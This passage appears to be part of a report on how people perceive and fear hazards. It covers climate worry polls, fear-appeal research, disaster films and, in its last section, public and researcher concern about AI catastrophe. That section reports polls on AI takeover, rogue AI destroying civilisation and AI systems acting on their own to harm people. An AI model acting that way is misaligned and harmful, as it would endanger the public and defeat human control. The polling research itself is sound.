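Gallup asks Americans every March how much they worry about global warming or climate change. Between 2009 and 2016, the share who worried "a great deal" was usually in the low to mid 30s, with a low of 25% in 2011. It reached 45% in 2017 and peaked at 46% in 2020. In March 2026, 44% worried a great deal, 22% a fair amount, 12% only a little and 23% not at all.

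Worry has risen since Weber wrote, as she predicted, but it has been about level since 2017, a period that includes the hottest years on record. If seeing the harm for themselves were steadily making people more worried, worry should have kept rising.

The question may miss some increases in worry, because a person who already worried a great deal in 2017 can't give a stronger answer now. Worry from recent experience may also fade quickly, so a flood could alarm one region for a few months without affecting a national poll the following March. Neither point explains why worry moved in opposite directions in the two main parties. The table gives Gallup's averages for the share who worry a great deal, from Global Government Forum's *Climate change concern among US citizens at near-record high* (2026).

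| | 2009–2016 | Since 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats | 49% | 69% |
| Independents | 29% | 45% |
| Republicans | 15% | 11% |

In 2026 only 6% of Republicans worried a great deal, the lowest share Gallup has recorded for them. Democrats' answers may be close to the top of the scale, but Republicans have become less worried even though their answers had plenty of room to rise.

The timing also fits Weber's prediction poorly. Worry reached its new level in 2017, the year Donald Trump first became president, and the weather didn't change that abruptly. Democrats may have become more worried because the government had stopped trying to deal with the problem, which would be a sensible reason to worry but doesn't depend on having lived through a disaster.

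### Whether living through extreme weather changes worry

Many Americans now say they have had the kind of experience that Weber expected to change minds. Change Research's *Americans Feel Climate Events, Split on Federal Action* (2026) reports a survey of 1,541 registered voters. Two-thirds said they had been through at least one extreme weather event in the past year, too many for them all to belong to one party. Yet fewer than half said that federal action on climate change mattered to them.

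The weather may still have had an effect, since people can worry without supporting federal action, and some of these voters might have cared even less without the storm or heatwave. To measure the effect, a researcher would need to know how worried people were beforehand and compare them with similar people who had normal weather.

What people say they have experienced also depends partly on what they already believe. Two neighbours can go through the same hot August, and one will remember an extreme event while the other remembers a warm month. Weber's 2020 essay still describes personal experience as a powerful teacher, but adds that "believing is seeing", meaning that people notice evidence that fits the beliefs they share with their group and miss evidence that doesn't. In 2006 she had expected people to learn from experience alone. By 2020 she thought they needed help to recognise the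 effects of climate change in their own lives, and that this might not work for everyone.

Her earlier footnote points to the same difficulty. After a flood, a family may well become afraid of floods. They will worry more about climate change only if they think it had something to do with the flood, and they can't see that from the flood itself. They have to accept somebody's explanation, usually one that depends on statistics about how often such floods used to happen. That may be why the people in the hazard survey dreaded extreme weather without dreading climate change. The two routes to worry, experience and description, also aren't really separate for this hazard, because people need a description before they can count a flood as experience of climate change.

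Climate change therefore has something in common with both floods and radon. The harm is easy to see, but the cause isn't.

### Whether people think climate change is far away

For years, the standard explanation for public calm about climate change was that people think it will happen in the distant future, in other places and to other people. Pictures of stranded polar bears supposedly reinforced this belief. UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023) explains that these pictures show animals most people have never encountered, in places most people will never visit.

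van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, reviewed the evidence and found little support for this explanation. Opinion polls show that most people think climate change is already happening, and close to home. People who see it as more distant aren't necessarily less likely to act on it, and making it seem closer doesn't reliably lead to more action.

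In the shock experiments, people felt more fear when they knew that a harm was close. But if most people already think climate change is close, and still dread it less than the average hazard, then a belief that the harm is remote can't be the main reason for their weak alarm.

The review doesn't settle the matter, because it deals more with action than with fear, and because people can mean different things by "happening now". Someone can believe that the climate is already changing and also believe, correctly, that much of the worst damage is decades away. A pollster who asks whether climate change has begun will count that person as seeing it as close. The experiments on timing address a different question, which is whether people feel that a serious harm is about to reach them.

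Still, the finding rules out the simplest version of the theory. Like the failure of construal level theory, it suggests that researchers relied too heavily on the idea that distance makes a hazard abstract and therefore seem harmless. A more likely reason for the low dread is that "climate change" names a process, and people find it easier to dread an event.

### The same hazard and different politics

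The party figures suggest a rival explanation, that people take their level of worry largely from the groups they belong to and the sources they trust. Since 2017, Democrats have been about six times as likely as Republicans to worry a great deal about climate change, although the hazard is equally delayed and abstract for both. A theory based only on the features of the hazard would predict roughly equal worry.

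A survey by Pew Research Center (2026) shows the same division. In it, 68% of Democrats and people who lean towards the party said that climate change is harming people in the US a great deal or quite a bit, and far fewer Republicans agreed. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports from the same poll that 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans want the government to do more. In the ten years that Pew has asked that question, the gap has always been at least 51 points.

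People have good reasons to rely on their group here. Hardly anyone can check a climate model, so accepting a forecast means trusting the people who made it or the people who pass it on. Political leaders also give their supporters strong signals. The Trump administration has stopped measuring carbon dioxide at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii and has left the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the main international body that assesses climate science. A Republican who trusts the administration has less reason to think there is something to fear.

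In the 1980s, the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky offered a deeper explanation, cultural theory, which holds that each group pays attention to the dangers that threaten its way of life and ignores others. People who prefer a clear hierarchy tend to see industry and technology as opportunities, while people who prefer equality tend to see them as threats. Industry causes climate change and governments would have to fix it, so the second group finds it easy to believe in and the first finds it uncomfortable. Weber's 2006 article discusses this theory and cites studies in which people's worldviews predicted how risky they thought climate change was, but her prediction that experience would correct the lack of worry did not take worldviews into account.

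The rival explanation fits the evidence on education better than Weber's does. Weber hoped that more teaching of science and statistics would lead at least some people to rely more on analysis, and so to see the risk more as climate scientists do. Insurance Journal reports that education is associated with beliefs about climate change only among Democrats. If people were calm because they couldn't follow the statistics, better-educated Republicans should also be more likely than other Republicans to accept what climate scientists say.

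But party identity causes only part of the difference in worry between the parties. Some people choose their party partly because of issues like this one. If a few worried Republicans leave the party each year, worry among Republicans will fall even though nobody has become less worried. Some people may also answer the question to show which side they are on. A Republican who says "not at all" may be expressing a view about environmental policy, just as Sjöberg thought that ratings of nuclear power expressed attitudes rather than emotions.

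Nearly half of right-leaning Americans under 30 say the US is doing too little about climate change, compared with 21% of Republicans over 50. A theory based on delay would predict this gap, because younger people will live through more of the damage. But they may also have weaker ties to the party or different friends and news sources, and the poll can't separate these explanations.

### How the two explanations fit together

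Group identity can't replace the theory of felt risk, because some nonpartisan hazards also raise little alarm. Flood insurance was hard to sell long before Americans divided over climate change, and testing a house for radon isn't a partisan issue. Identity also doesn't explain why people in the same survey dreaded storms but not climate change, which makes storms worse.

The two explanations also describe different stages of how people come to fear a hazard. Ellen Peters and Slovic found in 1996 that people with different worldviews saw technological risks differently, and that these differences were reflected in the feelings they attached to images of things like nuclear power. On that account, a person's group influences which images they associate with a hazard and how bad those images feel. The affect heuristic would still describe what happens inside each person, but it couldn't be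 used to predict who will worry.

The climate record only weakly supports Weber's first claim, that worry drives action. Democrats worry more and want more government action, but party loyalty could cause both. Her third claim has held up well, since people still feel little dread of climate change itself.

The second claim needs the most revision. Experience probably raises worry about hazards whose cause is obvious, as it seems to for floods. When people have to be told what caused the harm, experience will raise worry mainly among those who believe the explanation. The rise in worry that Weber expected therefore depends on trust as well as damage. Americans did become more worried in the decade after she wrote, but almost all of the lasting increase was among Democrats and independents.

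## Raising concern with images, stories and fear

People can learn to fear floods by living through one, but warnings about a global catastrophe have to raise concern before anyone has experienced it. A written description is sometimes enough. Weber reports that a growing number of parents refuse the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough after reading that it gives up to 1 child in 1,000 a high fever and about 1 in 14,000 a seizure. Doctors know the same figures, but most have vaccinated many children without seeing a seizure, and they tend to recommend the vaccine strongly.

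Reading alone was enough to alarm these parents, probably because a seizure in their own child is easy to picture. Most statistical hazards are harder to picture, so campaigners have tried to raise concern with vivid wording, stories, simulations, films and direct threats.

### Vivid wording, stories and simulations

If Loewenstein and colleagues are right about vividness, a vivid description should raise fear even without new evidence. Names seem to have this effect. Weber cites research by Marwan Sinaceur and Chip Heath in which reports about "mad cow disease" frightened people more than reports that used scientific names for it. She adds that the Bush White House told government departments to say "climate change" instead of "global warming". That change probably had less effect, since people in the later hazard survey reported equally low dread of both.

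Stories can do more than names, because they show how a harm comes about. In 1989 Hendrickx and colleagues found that warnings had more effect when they told the story of an accident than when they stated how often such accidents happen. The failed replications of the identifiable victim effect are a reason for caution, but those experiments were about giving money to strangers, whereas readers of a warning story can imagine the accident happening to them.

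Weber suggested simulating the future effects of climate change on people's homes, or on places they visit or value. She thought the idea was promising but had no direct test of it. Later evidence is discouraging, since making climate change seem closer doesn't reliably lead people to act. Showing people a picture of their own street under water might still work better than telling them that floods are coming soon, because it gives them something to imagine.

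Weber also proposed a method that doesn't depend on fear. When people decide whether to have something now or wait, they usually think first of reasons to have it now, which makes it harder to think of reasons to wait. She and her colleagues found that people became much less impatient when a prompt made them list the reasons to wait first. She thought the same method might help people consider climate policy fairly, but nobody knew whether it would change how at risk they felt.

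### What frightening messages achieve

A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger and what will happen to people who don't take the recommended action. Researchers have tested hundreds of them, mostly about health. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 participants. On average, people who received the more frightening message had attitudes, intentions or behaviour closer to its advice than people who received a milder message or none (a standardised effect of 0.29).

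That is a modest effect. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who got the frightening message would be closer to its advice about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message did nothing. The messages raised fear much more than they changed people's views and plans. Their effect on fear was 1.00 in the 71 samples that measured it, which means the person who got the frightening message would be the more afraid of the two about 76% of the time.

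| Messages compared | Standardised effect | Samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All fear appeals | 0.29 | 248 |
| With a statement that the action works or that people can do it | 0.43 | 92 |
| Without such a statement | 0.21 | 154 |
| Recommending a single action, such as a vaccination | 0.43 | 82 |
| Recommending a repeated action, such as exercise | 0.21 | 166 |
| Very frightening messages against moderately frightening ones | −0.05 | 21 |

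The usual explanation for why warnings work better when they mention an effective action comes from Howard Leventhal and, later, Kim Witte. A frightened person considers whether the action would remove the danger and whether they could carry it out. If they think both are true, they have a good reason to act. If not, they can still reduce their fear, though not the danger, by ignoring the message or deciding that it is exaggerated. Psychologists call this defensive avoidance.

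The idea that frightening messages can backfire became famous through an experiment that Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach published in 1953. High-school students heard one of three lectures on dental hygiene, and the most frightening lecture changed their habits the least. Some theorists concluded that fear makes a message more persuasive up to a point, and that more fear then makes it less persuasive.

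Later experiments don't generally show this pattern. Tannenbaum and colleagues looked at studies with at least three levels of fear and found almost no difference in effect between very frightening and moderately frightening messages. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on 21 samples (confidence interval −0.34 to 0.24), so extra fear could still do some harm or some good. They found no type of message or audience for which fear appeals reliably made things worse.

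A 1966 study by Leventhal and Jean Watts shows why a single experiment can mislead. Smokers who received the most frightening message about lung cancer were less willing to have a chest X-ray, but they cut down on smoking more. If Leventhal and Watts had measured only the X-rays, they would have concluded that the message failed. The smokers may have avoided the X-ray because, unlike smoking less, it could bring terrible news, though frightened people don't seem to avoid medical tests as a rule. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals worked about as well for tests and self-examinations (0.35) as for prevention (0.27).

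Threats have some effect even when they don't come with an effective action, but the action does seem to matter a lot. For example, a frightening HIV message that said condoms prevent infection raised people's intentions to follow its advice (0.76), while one that said infection was possible even with a condom slightly lowered them (−0.19). Each figure comes from only 30 people.

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated reassurance that an action works from reassurance that the reader can do it, which earlier reviews had mostly lumped together. Across 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants, fear appeals had an effect of 0.35 when they included reassurance that the action works and 0.18 when they didn't. Telling people they could do it made little difference (0.29 with and 0.31 without).

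Confidence in oneself may still matter. Only one experiment in Bigsby and Albarracín's collection varied the two kinds of reassurance independently, and a message can tell people that something is easy without convincing them. They also list results from Sheeran's review, which looked at whether people's beliefs had changed. The effect was 0.38 when people became more confident only in the action, and 0.98 when they also became more confident in themselves.

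These findings are hard to apply to warnings of a global catastrophe. A tetanus vaccine protects the person who gets it, but writing to a politician about nuclear weapons protects nobody unless many other people act too, so a campaigner can't honestly promise a reader that the letter will work.

These warnings also tend to stress how terrible the event would be. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that messages stressing only the severity of a harm had no reliable effect on behaviour. Messages did better when they also made readers feel personally at risk. One leaflet on breast cancer told women how common the disease was and then added, "You also run that risk!"

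The evidence that frightening messages about the environment work is weak. Bigsby and Albarracín found an effect of only 0.06 for environmental messages, compared with 0.55 for messages about cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues had found 0.24 for environmental and social topics, but they also counted changes in attitude, which Bigsby and Albarracín left out. Frightening people about the environment may change what they think more than what they plan to do, though each estimate is based on 13 samples or fewer.

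### A film about nuclear war

These experiments mostly used short messages, and most measured the results the same day. Films are longer and more vivid, and they sometimes reach enough people to affect a whole country. On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the United States and its effects on ordinary people in Kansas and Missouri. About 100 million people watched it, according to *‘Remember! It’s Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012).

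Supporters of a freeze on nuclear weapons hoped the film would win people over, and conservatives feared it would cause hysteria. Some psychiatrists advised people not to watch it alone. Members of a doctors' group that opposed nuclear weapons kept the next day free for distressed patients. Some viewers were badly upset, but the helplines received few calls.

Many people expected the film to turn the public against the arms race, as Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) recall in *Before and after the day after*. Overpeck describes a George Washington University poll that found no change in support for a freeze after the broadcast. *Time* magazine reported another poll in which more people supported President Reagan's nuclear policies afterwards, and fewer thought nuclear war was likely.

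Support had little room to grow, since in 1982 some polls had found that as many as eight in ten Americans already favoured a freeze. The polls also asked mainly about policy, so they could easily have missed a change in how people felt.

*Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) surveyed households two weeks before the film *The Day After* was broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war and had less desire to survive one. They had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent a war, yet they were more likely to say they intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities. This was especially true of people who had watched the film.

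The last result is hard to reconcile with the theory of fear appeals, which predicts that people who feel less able to help will turn away from the problem. Perhaps some did, while others became more determined, or perhaps people found it easier to say they would act than to believe it would work. The survey measured intentions, so it can't show how many people later went to a meeting or a march.

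Many of the changes also appeared among people who hadn't watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak think the publicity around it contributed, which is plausible after weeks of news coverage. But US-Soviet arms talks also broke down the week of the broadcast, which could have worried people whether or not they watched.

Fear didn't change views on policy partly because both sides agreed nuclear war would be horrible. Overpeck describes two families who watched the film for a television news programme. The one that favoured a freeze thought the film would wake people up, and the one that favoured deterrence thought it was propaganda. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that the film left him "greatly depressed". He responded by speeding up research on missile defence, and still insisted on putting new missiles in Europe. Fear may have made preventing a war seem more urgent to him, but it was no guide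 to how to do it.

How long the film held people's attention also varied. Six months later, one high-school senior told *The New York Times* that nuclear weapons would be a major factor in their first vote, partly because of the film. Another student said he and his friends had talked about it for a few days and then got tired of the subject.

### Whether Hiroshima had already supplied the images

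Nuclear war is the closest precedent for warnings about AI catastrophe, because millions of people feared it even though it had never happened at full scale. The comparison is imperfect, though, because nuclear attacks had happened on a smaller scale. The United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs in 1945, and photographs of the ruins went around the world. The Second World War had also left people with memories and pictures of burned cities and mass death. The makers of the film *The Day After* only had to show, on a larger scale, destruction that viewers already knew nuclear bombs could cause.

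This objection is right about where the fear came from. A film shouldn't be credited with creating it, especially after decades of other films about nuclear war, such as *On the Beach* in 1959. The fear was so well established that Reagan's officials tried to calm it. One said that everyone would survive a nuclear war if there were enough shovels to dig shelters.

But images of Hiroshima can't explain why the fear rose and fell, because the images stayed the same. In one poll in late 1981, three quarters of Americans expected a nuclear war within a few years. Powell, in a master's thesis, reports that such expectations peaked in 1982 and were already falling when *The Day After* aired in 1983. International tension, political speeches and a large protest movement are more likely causes, although tension was still high in 1983.

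People also feared effects of nuclear war far beyond what those photographs showed. Scientists including Carl Sagan warned that smoke from burning cities could cause a "nuclear winter" and perhaps human extinction, a danger known only from models. The nuclear case therefore suggests that people can extend their fear from a real event to a much larger imagined one. It is weak evidence that they can come to fear a catastrophe without such an event, and warnings about AI have no comparable event to draw on.

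### A film about sudden climate change

*The Day After Tomorrow*, released in May 2004, is a slightly better test of whether a film can substitute for historical experience of a disaster. In the film, global warming shuts down the Gulf Stream and brings on a new ice age within days. No viewer had seen anything like that, although they all knew what storms, floods and snow look like.

In *Does tomorrow ever come?*, Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006) questioned 301 filmgoers in Norwich, England, just before and just after they saw *The Day After Tomorrow*. Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale. About 26% of viewers became more concerned and 12% became less concerned, while 61% gave the same answer both times. Many were already very concerned when they arrived, so their scores couldn't have risen much.

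The film also made viewers think climate change was less likely to affect them. They rated their chance of experiencing it in their lifetime at 5.55 on an eight-point scale before the film and 5.32 afterwards. Lowe and colleagues suggest that the extreme events struck people as science fiction. One viewer complained that "you didn't know exactly where the truth ended and Hollywood started". A film can therefore help people picture a danger and still make it less believable, at least when it exaggerates.

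Another British survey had similarly mixed results. Inkstain's *Hollywood and Climate Change* (2004) describes how Andrew Balmford and colleagues surveyed some filmgoers before they saw the film and others afterwards. Those who had seen it wanted to spend more of an imaginary $1,000 on reducing greenhouse gases but understood the science less well.

Results from American surveys were more favourable. In his essay *The Day After Tomorrow*, Leiserowitz reports his own finding that 83% of people who had seen the film of the same name were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who hadn't. Viewers were also more convinced that climate change was real and more likely to say they would change their behaviour. These differences remained after he accounted for demographic and political factors.

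People who are already worried about the climate may be more likely to see a film about it, and statistical controls can't completely remove that problem. In Norwich, though, only 5% of viewers said they came out of interest in climate or environmental films, while 74% said they had liked the trailer. The film probably raised concern in both countries.

Even so, the film could have changed national opinion only slightly, because about 10% of Americans saw it. If it caused the entire 11-percentage-point difference in concern between viewers and everyone else, it raised concern across the country by about one point.

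The film's effects may also have faded quickly. Visits to websites about global warming rose during the period from 10 days before the release to 19 days after it. Lowe and colleagues brought 11 of the Norwich viewers back a month later. One who had been worried by the film said that "the feelings fade" as daily life goes on, but 11 people are too few to show how common that was.

Worry in the United States did rise over the next few years. Gallup found that 28% of Americans worried a great deal about global warming in March 2003, 36% in 2006 and 41% in 2007. A film that moved the average by a point at most can't explain much of the rise, and the same period included Hurricane Katrina and Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*. Worry had fallen back by 2011.

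The original article on the American surveys, *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), also distinguishes concern from worry. Many people said they were concerned about global warming, but fewer actively worried about it. This helps explain the issue's low salience, with people ranking it well below other problems even though most told pollsters it concerned them. A film may make more people concerned without changing that ranking.

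When asked in the cinema foyer minutes after the film, 44% of the Norwich viewers said they would try to do more for the climate than they already did, but fewer than 3% said they would join an environmental group or lobby the government.

### Whether one worry pushes out another

Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer suggested that people have a limited capacity for worry, so that when they worry more about one danger they worry less about others. Weber calls this the *finite pool of worry*. If it exists, a campaign that makes people more afraid of climate change or AI may also make them too relaxed about something else.

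Weber and two colleagues tested the idea with farmers in Argentina. The farmers planned a growing season and rated from 0 to 10 how much they worried about politics, the climate, the cost of supplies and crop prices. They then planned and rated again, this time with a forecast of bad weather. The forecast made them worry more about the climate and less about politics, though the political situation hadn't changed. Farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate, both without the forecast (a correlation of −0.50) and with it (−0.47).

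The drop in political worry is better evidence than the correlations, which could arise because farms differ. A farmer with good irrigation has less to fear from a drought and may see taxes as the main threat. But even the drop may reflect how people use rating scales. After reading that a drought is coming, a farmer might rate their worry about politics a 6 instead of a 7 by comparison, without feeling any calmer about it.

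The COVID-19 pandemic was a much larger test, because it gave almost everyone something new to worry about. Gallup found that Americans' worry about the climate stayed roughly level, when it should have fallen sharply. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same people in Britain in 2019 and June 2020, and found that their concern about climate change had held up. In a 2023 study that Weber herself co-wrote, people who worried more about COVID-19 also tended to worry more about climate change, although attention to climate change fell as attention to the pandemic grew.

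The Norwich results are also evidence against a fixed pool of worry. After watching a film about the climate, viewers became more concerned about radioactive waste and the loss of species too, and no less concerned about poverty or AIDS. Worry about one danger seems to spread to similar ones.

Attention is more likely than worry to be limited. A newspaper has only one front page, and a parliament can debate only so many bills, so a new danger can push an old one off the agenda even if people remain just as worried about the old one. This matters to campaigners who want political action.

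### Doing one thing and then stopping

Weber also noticed that worried people often do one thing about a danger and then stop, which she calls *single action bias*. In the early 1990s she studied American farmers who were concerned about global warming. They might change how they farmed, protect themselves against falling crop prices or lobby the government, but hardly any did more than one of these. She thinks fear prompts people to act and then fades after any protective step, whether or not the step was enough.

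The study of farmers' worries found a similar pattern. Farmers who could store grain on their farms were less likely to irrigate (a correlation of −0.52) or have crop insurance (−0.47). But they may have had good reasons, since someone who can store grain until prices recover has less need of insurance, and few farms can afford every kind of protection. To show that relief from worry was the cause, researchers would have to measure worry before and after farmers took a first precaution, and Weber doesn't report that anyone did.

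Her other example is even less direct. Radiologists who find one abnormality on an X-ray often stop looking and miss others. They may stop more because they feel the job is finished than because they are less afraid.

Still, the idea is a useful warning for anyone who plans to frighten people into action, because those people may take only the easiest step. Some of the Norwich viewers said in focus groups that the film had made them want to do more for the environment. They had mostly recycled more, and some found it hard to think of anything else they could do.

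## What people feel about AI catastrophe

People who warn about AI have no event like Hiroshima to point to. Research on fear supports two opposite predictions about how people will feel about an AI catastrophe.

### Too little fear or too much

One prediction is that AI catastrophe will raise little fear, because nobody has experienced it and the case for it rests on arguments about future systems. In a 2008 chapter on biases and global risks, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it. The writer Sam Harris said in a 2016 talk that people tend to find dangerous AI fun to think about when it should worry them.

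Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want the public to demand AI regulation, but they argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction are a poor way to achieve this. They say an AI takeover is abstract and unlike anything in people's own lives. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. Finally, people avoid reminders of their own death. This last reason is hard to reconcile with a lack of fear, though, because people have little need to avoid a warning that doesn't frighten them.

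The opposite prediction is that people will fear AI catastrophe more than the evidence justifies. The worst AI catastrophes would be fatal, uncontrollable and deadly to many people at once, the features most closely tied to dread. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* also associates dread with risks that are involuntary, unfair, hard to reduce and dangerous to future generations. AI catastrophe fits this description well, since it would endanger people who have never used chatbots as much as those who profit from them. It is also new, delayed and hard to observe, which are features of unknown risk.

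People also have plenty of images of AI catastrophe. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers rebel and wipe out humanity. *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* have since shown similar stories to much larger audiences. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that such films help people imagine losing control of AI, but think they also make it look like fantasy. *The Day After Tomorrow* had that effect on some of the Norwich filmgoers.

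### Ratings of AI and first reactions to it

Researchers could test the second prediction by having people rate AI catastrophe on the scales for dread and unknown risk. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* comes close, with ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including vaccination, nuclear energy and artificial intelligence, on nine scales such as calm–dread and known–unknown. But "artificial intelligence" covers spam filters and chatbots as well as anything that might kill people. People could rate it low on dread and still dread an AI catastrophe, just as they can dread storms without dreading climate change.

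Other researchers have used the same tradition to study how people weigh AI's risks against its benefits. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) studies the public, and *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares the public with academic AI experts, who see less risk and more benefit. The affect heuristic predicts this difference if people who choose to work on AI like it more, but the experts' greater knowledge could also explain it. Both studies measure people's judgements of AI's risk rather than their fear of it.

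People's first reactions to AI are mostly about harms other than catastrophe. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 American adults answered questions aloud in March and April. The largest group (33%) was concerned about AI but had mixed feelings. The most common worries were weak regulation, job loss and misinformation. A few people said that even the people building AI don't seem to feel in control of it.

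A question about jobs brought out more emotion. After hearing an AI executive's forecast that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, 48% expressed fear or firm opposition, and people talked about their own work and households. The survey also quoted Elon Musk's claim that AI is a greater danger than nuclear warheads, but asked only whether people trusted him to manage the risk. It missed a good chance to record how they felt about the danger.

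### Concern when a pollster asks

Most Americans say they are concerned when a pollster asks about AI and human survival. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Only 11% were not concerned at all. Earlier that month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

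People can easily say yes to a question like Quinnipiac's, since almost anyone would find the end of humanity concerning and the question is only about what could happen. In Quinnipiac University Poll's March survey, also called *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI in general. Nearly as many express concern about human survival, and some of them are probably expressing a general unease about AI.

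The figure was much lower when YouGov asked Americans in March 2026 how concerned they were that a technology will cause the end of the human race. Only 41% were concerned (14% of all respondents were very concerned), and 45% were not. Opinion may have changed in the six months between the polls, but the questions also differed. YouGov's didn't single out AI, and "will cause the end" is a much stronger claim than "could potentially threaten". In the same survey, 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy.

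Worry about AI differs less by party than worry about climate change does. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in September that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious. That gap is large, but much smaller than the sixfold difference in worry about the climate. If people take their level of worry partly from their party, they may not yet have a clear signal on AI.

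Many widely quoted polls aren't about catastrophe. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports how 3,488 adults felt in June about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life". Of these, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compares five surveys and finds more negative than positive views in all of them, although many people choose a middle answer when they can. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October AP-NORC poll in which eight in ten Americans wanted AI kept under human control. All these answers could come from people thinking about jobs and deepfakes.

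### How likely people think it is

More people think AI could destroy humanity than think it is likely to. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June, in which 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports a September Politico poll in which most Americans said they believed AI could destroy humanity. The results can both be right even if opinion didn't change between the polls, because someone who puts the chance at 5% would agree that AI could destroy humanity but not that it is likely to.

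Asking about a specific period also seems to lower the share of people who think extinction from AI is likely. In spring 2023, YouGov set no time limit and found that 44% of Americans thought AI was very or somewhat likely to cause human extinction. That April, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults about specific periods. Of these, 22% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely in the next 50 years, and 9% thought so for the next 10. The answer options differed as well, so the time limit may not explain the whole drop. Still, some people who call extinction "likely" may be thinking of a distant future, and the experiments on delay suggest they would feel little fear of it now.

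### Which harms worry people most

When people choose among possible harms from AI, they tend to rank catastrophe low. The largest survey, which YouGov conducted for the AI company Anthropic in November and December 2025, covered 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI* reports that 64% worried about job losses, 56% about people losing the ability to think for themselves and 52% about misinformation. A rogue AI destroying civilisation came last, at 27%.

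A quarter of the population is still many people, and a worry can rank last and still be strong. But other surveys show the same order. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. A University of Zurich study also found that people worried more about AI's immediate risks than about a threat to humanity's existence.

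People who list job losses first may partly be making a reasonable judgement about probability, since job losses are much more likely than extinction on most forecasts. They may also be choosing the harm they can most easily imagine happening to them.

The harm people expect from AI often seems to be harm to others. In a 2025 survey of 2,519 Americans by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 48.6% thought AI was very or extremely risky for society, but only 24.1% thought it was for themselves. Extinction would kill the respondent too, so anyone thinking of it should have rated both risks similarly. Many of those who called AI very risky for society must either have had another harm in mind or have failed to connect extinction with their own lives.

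Liking a useful product may also reduce worry, as the affect heuristic predicts. In Anthropic's survey, 54% of people who used AI every day at work worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who never used it. But the people who use AI most may have the safest jobs. Age differences in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults, don't fit the prediction. People under 30 stood out for using AI, yet 48% of them expected it to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over.

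### What AI researchers worry about

AI researchers know the argument for catastrophe better than the public does, but few of them name it as their main worry. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of researchers in more than 90 countries. The researchers answered "What worries you most about AI?" in their own words, and the survey team sorted 3,718 answers by topic. The table shows the four most common worries and three that bear on AI catastrophe.

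| Worry | Share of answers |
| --- | --- |
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Loss of human agency or meaning | 1.0% |

Karanam sees these results as a corrective to headlines about extinction, which is fair if the headlines imply that most researchers think about little else. But the answers varied so much that even the most common worry accounted for only about one in ten. The usual explanation of how a catastrophe would happen is a failure of alignment, that is, a failure to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. Counting the last three rows together raises the share to as much as 8.4%, close to the share for misinformation.

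The question also measures what is most on researchers' minds, not how large they think the risk is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could honestly answer "misuse". The answers date from 2025 or earlier, so they can't show how researchers feel about the much more capable systems of late 2026.

### How high AI ranks among public problems

The public looks least alarmed about AI when people rank it against other issues. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, while 25% of all voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction but left it out of their top two. Fewer than one in ten of those who thought extinction was likely made AI a top issue, so most of the 6% must have had other reasons, such as jobs.

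The way a survey asks about priorities greatly affects the answers. Americans answer Gallup's *Most Important Problem* question in their own words, while Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked 39 issues using a January survey of 8,559 people. The British firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries (GZERO Media, 2026).

| Survey | What people were choosing | Result for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
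| Gallup, autumn 2026 | The country's most important problem, in their own words | 1% named advancing computers or technology |
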